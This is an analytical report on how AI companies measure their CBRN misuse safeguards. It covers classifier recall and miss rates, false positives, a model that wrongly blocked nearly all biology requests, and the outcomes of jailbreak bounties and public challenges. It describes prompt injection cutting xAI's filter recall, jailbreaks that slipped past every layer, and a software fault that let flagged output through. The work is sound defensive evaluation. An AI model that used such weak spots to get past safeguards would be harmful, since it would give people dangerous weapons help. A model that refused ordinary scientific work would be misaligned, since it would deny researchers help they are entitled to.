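To get a valid combined figure, a developer would send one set of attacks through the complete system and count the harmful answers that reach the user. The monitor's recall on answers that have already got past the model would also help. OpenAI has something close to this for GPT-5. It reviewed 60 jailbreak examples from an outside testing campaign and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. This looks much better than 80%, but the examples came from only six groups of similar attacks, and government testers found a jailbreak that got past every layer.

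Correlation between misses over time also matters, as it does for Anthropic's block rates. If the monitors had an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful exchange, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. But an attacker who found one reliable way to disguise requests might trigger no flags at all.

### xAI's filter

xAI relied on a simpler arrangement. Its filters for biological and chemical weapons check the user's request, and anything they miss is left to the model's own refusals. In the Grok 4 card of August 2025, xAI described the filters as narrow and focused on particular topics. They were meant to stop detailed help with the critical steps that the company had identified in its risk framework. It gave no miss rate for them. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper and faster version, again described the filters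 without measuring them.

The first miss rates appeared in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, dated 17 November 2025. A miss rate, or false negative rate, is 1 minus recall.

| Requests for restricted knowledge | Miss rate, direct requests | Miss rate with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Chemistry | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Prompt injection usually means planting instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of its original ones. Here it seems to mean adding text to a request to mislead the filter. When xAI did this, its biology filter missed nearly seven times as many requests. The filter would almost always stop a person who asks openly, but the tested attacks would get past it one time in five. The one-in-five rate is more relevant to a persistent attacker, who can try again after a failure.

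These rates are weak evidence about the filters that protected Grok 4 at its launch. xAI described the Grok 4.1 filter as new and more robust, so the older one may have been worse. The company tested only single messages from an internal collection whose size it did not publish. It also gave no precision or false positive rate, and a low miss rate is hard to interpret without one of these.

xAI also corrected its earlier results for the model's own refusals. The Grok 4 card had reported that the model answered 0% to 1% of harmful requests, on a test that covered many kinds of crime in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, the company discovered that an error in the settings had restricted the earlier tests to the English prompts. On the full multilingual set, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% of harmful requests. xAI warned that the old and new results are not directly comparable,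 so the increase doesn't show that the model had become less safe. It does mean that the near-zero rates published for Grok 4 were evidence about English only.

Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered at most 2% of requests when xAI added a jailbreak, fewer than it answered without one. xAI did not explain why. The model may have classified the standard jailbreak templates as attacks, or the jailbreak test may have counted only requests that the model would otherwise have refused.

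### Google's missing figure

Google DeepMind published no recall, miss rate or block rate for the CBRN safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It based its case for the safeguards partly on the many chances they would have to detect misuse during a long project.

This argument is sound in principle, but its strength depends on the missing detection rate. Over 60 independent interactions, a detection rate of 5% per interaction gives a 95% chance of noticing the attacker at least once, while a rate of 1% gives only a 45% chance. If the attacker has found a method that the safeguards reliably miss, further interactions add almost nothing to the chance of detection. Without a detection rate, or a test of how that rate changes under attack, outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies to Google's system.

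### Comparing the companies

OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed 16% of harmful requests in a test that OpenAI had filled with jailbreaks and borderline cases. xAI's biology filter missed 3% of harmful requests made directly and 20% of those with prompt injection. Because the tests differed, the 3% and 16% figures do not show that xAI's safeguard was five times as good.

Recall on a mixed test set is an average, weighted by how many items of each kind the set contains. With the two rates that xAI published, the recall of its biology filter would be:

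recall = (share of direct requests) × 0.97 + (share with prompt injection) × 0.80

A test set of about 22% direct requests and 78% requests with prompt injection would give a recall of 0.838, the same as OpenAI's reasoning monitor. A tester could get any result between 0.80 and 0.97 by changing only the mixture. Much of the difference between companies could therefore come from how they built their tests. The same applies to comparisons with Anthropic, whose block rates ranged from 64.6% to 100% for a single set of classifiers.

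The companies also differ on what counts as harmful. OpenAI includes high-risk dual-use biology, which covers much legitimate research, whereas xAI tested requests for what it called restricted knowledge. A broad definition includes more ambiguous cases, which makes high recall harder to achieve, but it may still protect better than a narrow definition with a higher score. The measurements also cover different parts of a conversation. xAI's filter checks only the request, while OpenAI's monitors also check the model's answer, which can reveal a harmful exchange even when the request looked innocent.

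Comparing filters, however accurately, can't show which product is safer, because developers differ in how much they rely on the filter and how much on the model to block harmful requests. A weak filter matters less if the model itself refuses well. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that nearly all refusals by Grok 4.6, a 2026 model, came from the model itself, while the other systems in its analysis relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation.

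LatchBio's refusal benchmark gives complete systems the same tasks and measures both how often they refuse disguised or hazardous tasks and how often they complete routine biological work. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was the only system tested to score above 50% on both. This comparison is more useful than comparing companies' internal miss rates, because the tasks are shared and a system can't do well by refusing everything. The result also suggests that performance was still modest, since a score just above 50% would mean the system handled almost half the tasks in a category wrongly.

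### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI did not report monitor scores regularly. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) referred readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of the biological safeguards. In April, OpenAI described the biological safeguard tests for GPT-5.5 without giving recall or precision. Persistent expert testers could still jailbreak the model itself, but the reasoning monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks they found. At launch, the full system blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

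That result shows that OpenAI had fixed the known jailbreaks, which is worth establishing before a release, but it doesn't replace a measurement of recall. A developer that finds ten jailbreaks and fixes all ten can report complete success no matter how many remain undiscovered.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains better measurements of the model's own resistance. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, including some on biological risks, and OpenAI gives margins of error for the results. Half of the prompts were written by an attacking model not used in Astra's safety training, which makes the test more informative about unfamiliar attacks. In another test, automated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. This test is closer than single prompts to how a persistent person behaves.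 But OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards it uses in production, so the results correspond to the 0.879 for ChatGPT agent, not to the monitors' scores.

xAI's reporting changed as well. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the table of filter miss rates is gone. What remains is a statement that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The Grok 4.1 card had contained the same statement, next to a table showing that the filter missed a fifth of biology requests with prompt injection. The sentence could therefore be true of a filter with a substantial weakness.

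By July, xAI had switched to a different measure. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that, with all its safeguards running, the system refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. Testing the layers together avoids having to multiply separate scores and is closer to what a user would encounter. However, xAI no longer reported jailbreak results for biology separately. In its jailbreak test, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused across all subjects.

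Results from the new measure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The Grok 4.1 filter, tested on its own, had a miss rate of 0.00 on direct chemistry requests, while the whole Grok 4.5 system failed on 3.3% of dangerous chemistry requests. xAI also changed the test set, and a harder set is at least as likely to explain the higher rate as weaker safeguards are.

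## Wrongful blocks, computing cost and the versions tested

A block rate means little without the false positive rate of the same system at the same setting. A filter that blocked every biology question would catch every harmful one, but it would also make the product useless to biologists.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful blocks when they chose the thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful blocks by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Looser limits would have raised the block rate without improving the classifiers.

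A fair comparison of two classifiers sets both to the same rate of wrongful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues set each design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, then compared how many attacks each one missed.

### Six systems under one name

Anthropic has called several systems Constitutional Classifiers, and its best-known figures come from different versions but are easy to mistake for results from one system. In the summary of their study, Sharma and colleagues mention over 3,000 hours of human attacks and, two sentences later, a 0.38% rise in refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the January 2026 version, also describes the bug bounty and the 0.38% rise as if they concerned a single system.

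| System | Weapons covered | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost | Main test against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | CBRN | About 44% | Not reported | Thousands of hours of human attack |
| Improved prototype | CBRN | About 1.74% | Not reported | Replay of prompts written against the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% extra | 10,000 synthetic attempts |
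| Public-challenge version | Chemical | Target higher than at launch | Not reported | Human attack in an open contest |
| Launch version, May 2025 | Biological | Not reported at launch | Not reported | Fixed prompt sets, bug bounty and other red teaming |
| January 2026 version | CBRN | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's | Over 1,700 hours of human attack |

The prototype's record against human attackers is impressive, but it is partly due to a refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues themselves called impractically high. The system turned away almost half of what ordinary users sent, which made it harder for attackers to find wording it would accept.

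The improved prototype refused about 25 times less traffic, yet it let through fewer of the sampled red-team prompts. So the trade-off is strict only for a given classifier, and better training can reduce both kinds of error. The evidence for the improved version is weaker, though, because people had written those prompts to beat the old system and nobody had yet tried to adapt them to the new one.

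The 0.38% comes from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by calculating what the classifiers would cost at Anthropic's public rates on 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Input made up about 97% of the text the classifiers read, so nearly all of the extra cost came from checking what users sent. List prices are only a rough guide to how much computing the classifiers use.

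None of these figures describes the system that protected Claude Opus 4. That system had smaller classifiers and a lower false positive target, and Anthropic warned that it might be less robust than the public challenge results implied. The launch version scored better on old bounty attacks, which is some reassurance, but it had not undergone thousands of hours of attacks.

Anthropic's safeguards report gave no refusal rate for ordinary traffic at launch, but later statements allow a rough estimate. Anthropic said when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers, and by half since the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May. If the starting point was 0.38%, the rate was about 0.076% in May and 0.038% in September. Cunningham and colleagues later published nearly the same rates, 0.073% for the previous generation of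 classifiers and 0.038% for a successor. The launch version therefore probably refused around one query in 1,300.

### What the January 2026 system improved

Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed real traffic without replacing the live system. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

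Anthropic presented the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison uses a chemistry-only research system as its baseline, and it may also mix units, since the older rate is per conversation and the newer one is per query. If a conversation contained four queries on average, 0.05% per query could mean up to 0.2% per conversation. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that the previous generation refused in production. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, although differences in traffic could explain gaps this small.

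The larger gain was in computing, with the final system's classifiers needing 3.5% as much as the previous generation's. Anthropic estimated that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

The system uses less compute because it checks in two stages, as OpenAI does. The first stage is a probe on the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute to run. In the December trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges ended in a refusal. Users never notice the probe's false alarms, so the developer can make the probe very sensitive.

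Computing cost limits how good a classifier a company can afford to run on every conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same limit on wrongful blocks. A developer that shrinks its classifier to save computing will usually miss more attacks or annoy more users with wrongful blocks.

### Why almost every block is a mistake

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means that nearly all the people a system blocks are harmless, because dangerous queries are so rare. The relation is:

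precision = recall × (share of queries that are dangerous) / (share of queries blocked)

If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, ten million queries would include 100 dangerous ones. A system that blocks 0.05% of all queries would block 5,000 of the ten million. If it caught all 100 dangerous queries, 2% of its blocks would be correct and the other 4,900 would be mistakes. If it caught only half, 1% would be correct. Precision could rise above 2% only if the system blocked fewer harmless queries.

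The one in 100,000 is an assumption, because the true share is unknown. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) reports on five case studies that Anthropic published in 2026 about users who had tried to hide the purpose of their research. They don't give a rate, because they don't show how many attempts went unnoticed or how much traffic the company searched. If dangerous queries were ten times as common as assumed here, the ceiling would rise to 20%, and most blocks would still be wrong.

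Anthropic described its 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although Cunningham and colleagues defined it as the share of all queries refused. Dangerous queries are so rare that the two numbers are almost identical.

Precision is much higher on a test set with many harmful items. A classifier might catch 90% of harmful queries and wrongly block 0.05% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it would make about 900 correct blocks and perhaps one mistake, for a precision of about 99.9%. On the ten million queries above, the same classifier would make 90 correct blocks and 5,000 mistakes, for a precision of 1.8%.

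The 0.647 precision OpenAI reported for its reasoning monitor came from deliberately hard cases, so it doesn't predict how often the monitor's flags would be correct in live use. Precision there could be lower, because harmful material is much rarer in ordinary traffic, or higher, because the harmless material is much easier to recognise.

With precision this low, a single block is very weak evidence against a user, but repeated blocks are more informative. If wrongful blocks were independent, an ordinary user who sent 60 queries would have about a 3% chance of being blocked even once at the January 2026 rate. An attacker who sent 60 undisguised dangerous queries to a classifier with 90% recall would be blocked about 54 times. However, wrongful blocks are not independent, and they fall most heavily on people who work in the fields the classifiers cover.

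### The burden on scientists

Sharma and colleagues measured wrongful blocks with their chemical-weapons version. It raised the refusal rate across all traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but it blocked a further 3.4% of 1,000 everyday chemistry queries that the model itself had not refused. It wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist who asked 60 questions like GPQA's would have about 16 blocked, and a simple count of blocks could make that chemist look like an attacker.

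Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes when the researchers held robustness constant. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the small classifiers were not capable enough in advanced chemistry to separate harmless requests from harmful ones. This implies that the problem should shrink as models improve. Meanwhile, a company that chooses a small classifier to save computing will generally block more of scientists' harmless requests. The low-compute probe in the January 2026 system may have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though they gave no number.

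When Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks, the share of GPQA biology questions they wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the retrained classifiers had probably become more likely to block biology in general, and expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would help. A developer that patches its classifiers often but measures wrongful blocks only on ordinary traffic could miss such increases, because graduate-level biology is too small a part of that traffic to change the average much.

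Looser restrictions for vetted researchers can relieve some of this burden. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions, and in describing it OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary protections "can create high friction for some researchers". Such a programme lets a company keep a strict threshold for everyone else, but the company must screen the people it exempts.

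In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic called the probably harmless requests it chose to block a "safety margin" and said this margin was larger than in any earlier launch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

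A block on Fable 5 usually disrupts the user's work less than an outright refusal, because the system sends the request to a weaker model. That model can still answer a question about a blood test but would be less help to someone building a weapon. Since wrongful blocks are less disruptive, a stricter threshold is easier to justify, though only for people whose work the weaker model can do.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that rewritten and retrained classifiers had cut these handovers by about 85% for biology. Most of the reduction was in medical and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised vetted life scientists access to a version of Fable 5.1 with looser biology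 safeguards.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifiers would still generally catch harmful and dual-use material, but it published no miss rate for the system before or after the change. The original classifiers blocked nearly all plainly worded biology questions, so they could miss very few dangerous ones. The new classifiers have to distinguish between such questions, and the 85% reduction does not measure how many dangerous ones they now let through.

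## Bug bounties and public jailbreak challenges

To test their safeguards against attackers who adapt, Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders money for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's published results range from no universal jailbreaks in thousands of hours of testing to four against a single system. OpenAI's announcements give rules and prizes but no results.

### The prototype bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the first of these programmes over two months with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers were admitted. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three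 times.

Participants had to find one strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. The strict prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, protected the model. Rewards rose with the number of answers that reached the half-detail pass mark, up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

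Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 28 were excluded: 17 as not applicable, nine for attacking the wrong subject and two because a resubmission replaced them. None of the remaining 85 answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of a helpful-only answer, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The programme paid out $95,000.

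"No universal jailbreak" here means that nobody got answers to all ten questions, so an attack that got nine would not have changed the headline result. The researchers' own definition of a universal jailbreak is less strict, requiring answers to only the vast majority of questions. The outcome also depended heavily on the hardest questions. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest one, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest, so a slightly different list of ten could have produced a different headline result.

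One report did at first seem to clear all ten. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers, which let through some text that the output classifier had already flagged, so they didn't count it as a classifier failure. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed. Anthropic later changed its policy, and its May 2025 safeguards report recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

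### How the researchers estimated the hours

The "over 3,000 hours" in accounts of this bounty is a rounded lower limit. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody had timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues worked the figure out from usage logs:

1. They divided time into intervals of equal length, called buckets.
2. They counted a participant as active throughout any bucket in which that person sent at least one query.
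3. They multiplied the number of active buckets by the bucket's length.

With five-minute buckets, someone who sent queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:12 would get credit for ten minutes. Longer buckets count more of the time spent reading and thinking between queries, so the total depends on the bucket length. The researchers chose the length whose totals best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a paid survey. If those participants overstated their hours, as the researchers thought possible, the total is too high.

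The interval is wide because Sharma and colleagues calibrated it against the survey responses. They repeatedly fitted the method to 45 responses and checked it on the other 24, and they needed limits that would nominally give a 99.9% interval to contain the reported total 90% of the time. Automated traffic mattered much less, since leaving out queries sent faster than a person could plausibly type changed the estimate by under 150 hours.

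The 183 active participants worked a total of 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. Some must have worked much longer and many much less, but the published total doesn't show how many made a sustained attempt.

### The February 2025 public challenge

Anthropic opened a version of its chemical-weapons classifiers to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels with one question each, and an automated grader showed participants whether an answer had passed. Participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours.

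Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two cleared every level without relying on one general strategy. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, but it paid $55,000 in total so that all four received something.

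Sources disagree on whether 339 people took part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge or passed its first question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives 339 as the number of participants, and the text of Anthropic's results post refers to 339 people attempting to jailbreak the system. But the chart in the same post shows 339 users passing the first question, and the safeguards report agrees with the chart. If the chart is right, an unknown number of other people tried and never passed a level, and the share of participants who cleared all eight was below the 1.2% implied by four out of 339.

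The prototype bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, and the public challenge produced one in about 3,700. This difference is not evidence that the later classifiers were weaker. If both systems had been equally hard to break, a single success would have fallen in the challenge about 44% of the time, because the challenge accounted for 44% of the total hours. The February challenge also had easier rules for attackers, who could consult the grader as often as they liked.

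### What "50 hours" measures

Anthropic estimated that the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. It used that mean to explain the size of its later bounty. A top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour, which is attractive pay for a skilled tester.

That hourly rate applies only to winners. Averaged over all participants, the February challenge paid about $15 an hour ($55,000 for 3,700 hours), and the prototype bounty paid about $20. A professional who wasn't confident of succeeding would have earned more from ordinary work, so the rewards probably drew people who were unusually confident or who enjoyed the problem.

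The 50-hour average also counts only the entrants who succeeded. Dividing everyone's total effort by the number of successful entrants gives 925 hours per success. A very capable attacker would need something closer to 50 hours, since the 925 hours includes the time spent by people who failed. Neither figure shows how long a typical participant would have needed, because nearly all of them stopped or ran out of time before succeeding. The seven-day limit also lowers the 50-hour average, because someone working ten hours a day could put in at most 70 hours and would not have succeeded if they needed 100.

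Real attackers would face obstacles that the contest removed. The successful entrants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question, and at least three hours of active work on the eighth after solving the other seven. Someone building a weapon has no grader and would have to test an answer by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers.

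The grader's errors affected few outcomes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Anthropic fixed the errors and regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

One reason to expect the hours to fall is that classifier-guarded models were new in early 2025, and Anthropic expected jailbreakers to learn techniques suited to them. It also expected defenders to improve, and did not predict which side would gain more.

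### The May 2025 bounty

Anthropic (2025) ran another invite-only bounty just before it launched Claude Opus 4. Researchers from the previous year's programme and new applicants attacked an unreleased update of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 per verified universal jailbreak, though the safeguards report gives the range of rewards as $1,500 to $26,000. The bounty closed on 18 May, and on launch day, four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

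This bounty should have been the most informative of all, because participants were trying to break something close to the launch system, but Anthropic disclosed very little about the result. Its safeguards report says that the bounty and other red teaming together revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that Anthropic had effective fixes for all of them. It doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or how many of the jailbreaks were universal.

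Some of the missing numbers may have appeared eight months later in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.), which reports red-teaming results for a "last-generation" pair of input and output classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the May bounty. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight and took skilled participants 27 hours on average to find, by their own account. The paper doesn't link these results to a particular bounty, so the connection to May is an inference. If it is correct, the "small number" from May 2025 included universal jailbreaks.

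### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI opened its first biological bounty on the day it launched ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get the agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one universal prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). OpenAI restricted entry to people it had vetted, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

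The terms changed slightly with each model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes but required that the jailbreak not trigger moderation. This makes the challenge harder and more realistic, since real attackers may lose their accounts if they are flagged repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

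None of these announcements mentions whether anyone had won an earlier prize, and the doubled reward doesn't show it either. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody was succeeding and it wanted stronger entrants, or because people were succeeding and it wanted to hear from them first.

| Programme | Model | Questions | Top reward announced | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours |
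| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | $20,000 | One universal and one borderline in about 3,700 hours |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not announced | $25,000 | A "small number" of jailbreaks, combined with other testing |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
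| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | None |

Developers can easily justify keeping jailbreak prompts secret, because anyone can copy a published one. That reason doesn't apply to the number of entrants, the hours they spent or whether anyone won. Anthropic published all three for its February 2025 challenge while withholding details that would help an attacker.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take a lot of effort and resources to find. That is a sensible aim, and the hours spent by bounty participants would measure it directly. The card does give a figure for OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents. But GPU hours are not interchangeable with human hours, and OpenAI evaluated the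 jailbreaks from that search on cybersecurity tasks.

### Discovery rates in the January 2026 study

Cunningham and colleagues published the most detailed results from any of these programmes, including vulnerability counts and query totals for four systems. Their discovery rate per thousand queries adjusts for participants attacking some systems much more than others.

The counts are very small, so the rates need margins of error, which the study doesn't give. If discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% limits for the rate are:

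lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2*n*) / 2*Q*

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2*n* + 2) / 2*Q*

Here *n* is the number of vulnerabilities, *Q* is the number of queries in thousands, and χ²(*p*; *k*) is the *p* quantile of the chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. For a single vulnerability, the limits on the expected count are 0.025 and 5.57. Over 198 thousand queries, this is a rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

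| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and the final system's upper limit is well above the last generation's measured rate. On these numbers alone, the final system could be anywhere from somewhat easier to break than the last generation to several times as hard.

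Two intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so it helps to compare the systems directly. Participants found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities across the last-generation and final systems, and the final system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, there would have been about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final system. The same calculation for the exchange classifier gives 25%. Reliably distinguishing rates of 0.0187 and 0.005 would take roughly a million queries on each system.

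Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the last generation's rate. If nothing had improved, a split that favourable to them would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The redesign therefore probably helped, but there is almost no evidence for the ranking among the three.

Even that conclusion assumes that queries were comparable across campaigns, and they may not have been. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The last two changes should have produced more and better attacks. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with an attack that worked on six of the eight had less reason to report it, which would lower the number of high-risk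 vulnerabilities reported without making the system safer.

Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits, so participants may have tried more variants of each idea, which would lower the rate per query too. The final system received about 114 queries for each estimated hour of work, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that scripts sent many of them. If one script had sent 100,000 of the 198,000 queries without success, excluding those queries would roughly double the system's measured rate.

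Cunningham and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant traffic out of the total by counting only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They called the discovery rate their main measure because the others depend even more on how much testing a system received. For example, the minimum discovery time tends to fall as testers find more vulnerabilities. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum for any of the four systems. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours, the shortest of 13 would average 2.3 hours.

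### What no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours rules out

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. For a count of zero, the one-sided 95% upper limit is simple:

highest plausible rate = −ln(0.05) / hours ≈ 3 / 1,736

A system that yielded one universal jailbreak every 580 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of yielding none in 1,736 hours. For the prototype bounty, the same 5% chance corresponds to an average of one every 1,580 hours, or one every 1,080 hours if the true effort was at the low end of the estimate.

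For one person working full-time, 580 hours is about 14 or 15 weeks. Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker with weeks or months to spend, so the result doesn't rule out that someone as skilled as the participants could find a universal jailbreak in that time. The result is also weak evidence of improvement over the previous generation. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the older system and none in the final one, but the older system received many more queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 37% chance that all four jailbreaks would be found in the older one.

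The formula also counts every hour equally, whether one person works for 1,000 hours or 1,000 people work for one hour each. But people learn about a system as they attack it, so it matters how the hours are divided. If a universal jailbreak always took a skilled person 40 hours, sixty people working 29 hours each would put in 1,740 hours without finding it, while one person working 40 hours would find it. The distribution of hours per participant would therefore be more useful than the total, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

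A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, as happened with the two-stage cascade. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues reported that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has a different design, but its result of zero universal jailbreaks comes from the same kind of programme and could have the same limitation.

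### Who takes part and what the payment rewards

Bounty participants are better at jailbreaking than most would-be attackers, though they are at a disadvantage in other ways. Most of the people Anthropic invited had jailbroken models before, while the novice in the developers' threat models has probably never broken a classifier. A bounty is therefore a demanding test of whether a novice could get past the safeguards alone, but a weaker test of whether anyone could. This matters because a novice may only need a copy of a working jailbreak that someone else has found.

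The selection rules exclude some people who might be very good at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic screened participants for ethics, which was hard to avoid when asking strangers to extract weapons information, but it means that nobody was chosen to resemble a malicious user. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement will deter researchers who want to publish. Its main prizes in 2025 went only to the first success, so participants who suspected that someone else was ahead had little reason to continue, and even a published list of winners would give little indication of how many jailbreaks exist.

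Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in the prototype bounty mainly exploited the grading rather than weaknesses in the classifiers. The answers in these reports scored well on the rubric but were much less useful than a helpful-only model's, so some successes were weaker than they looked. The payment rule could also hide stronger attacks, since participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached the halfway mark. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail.

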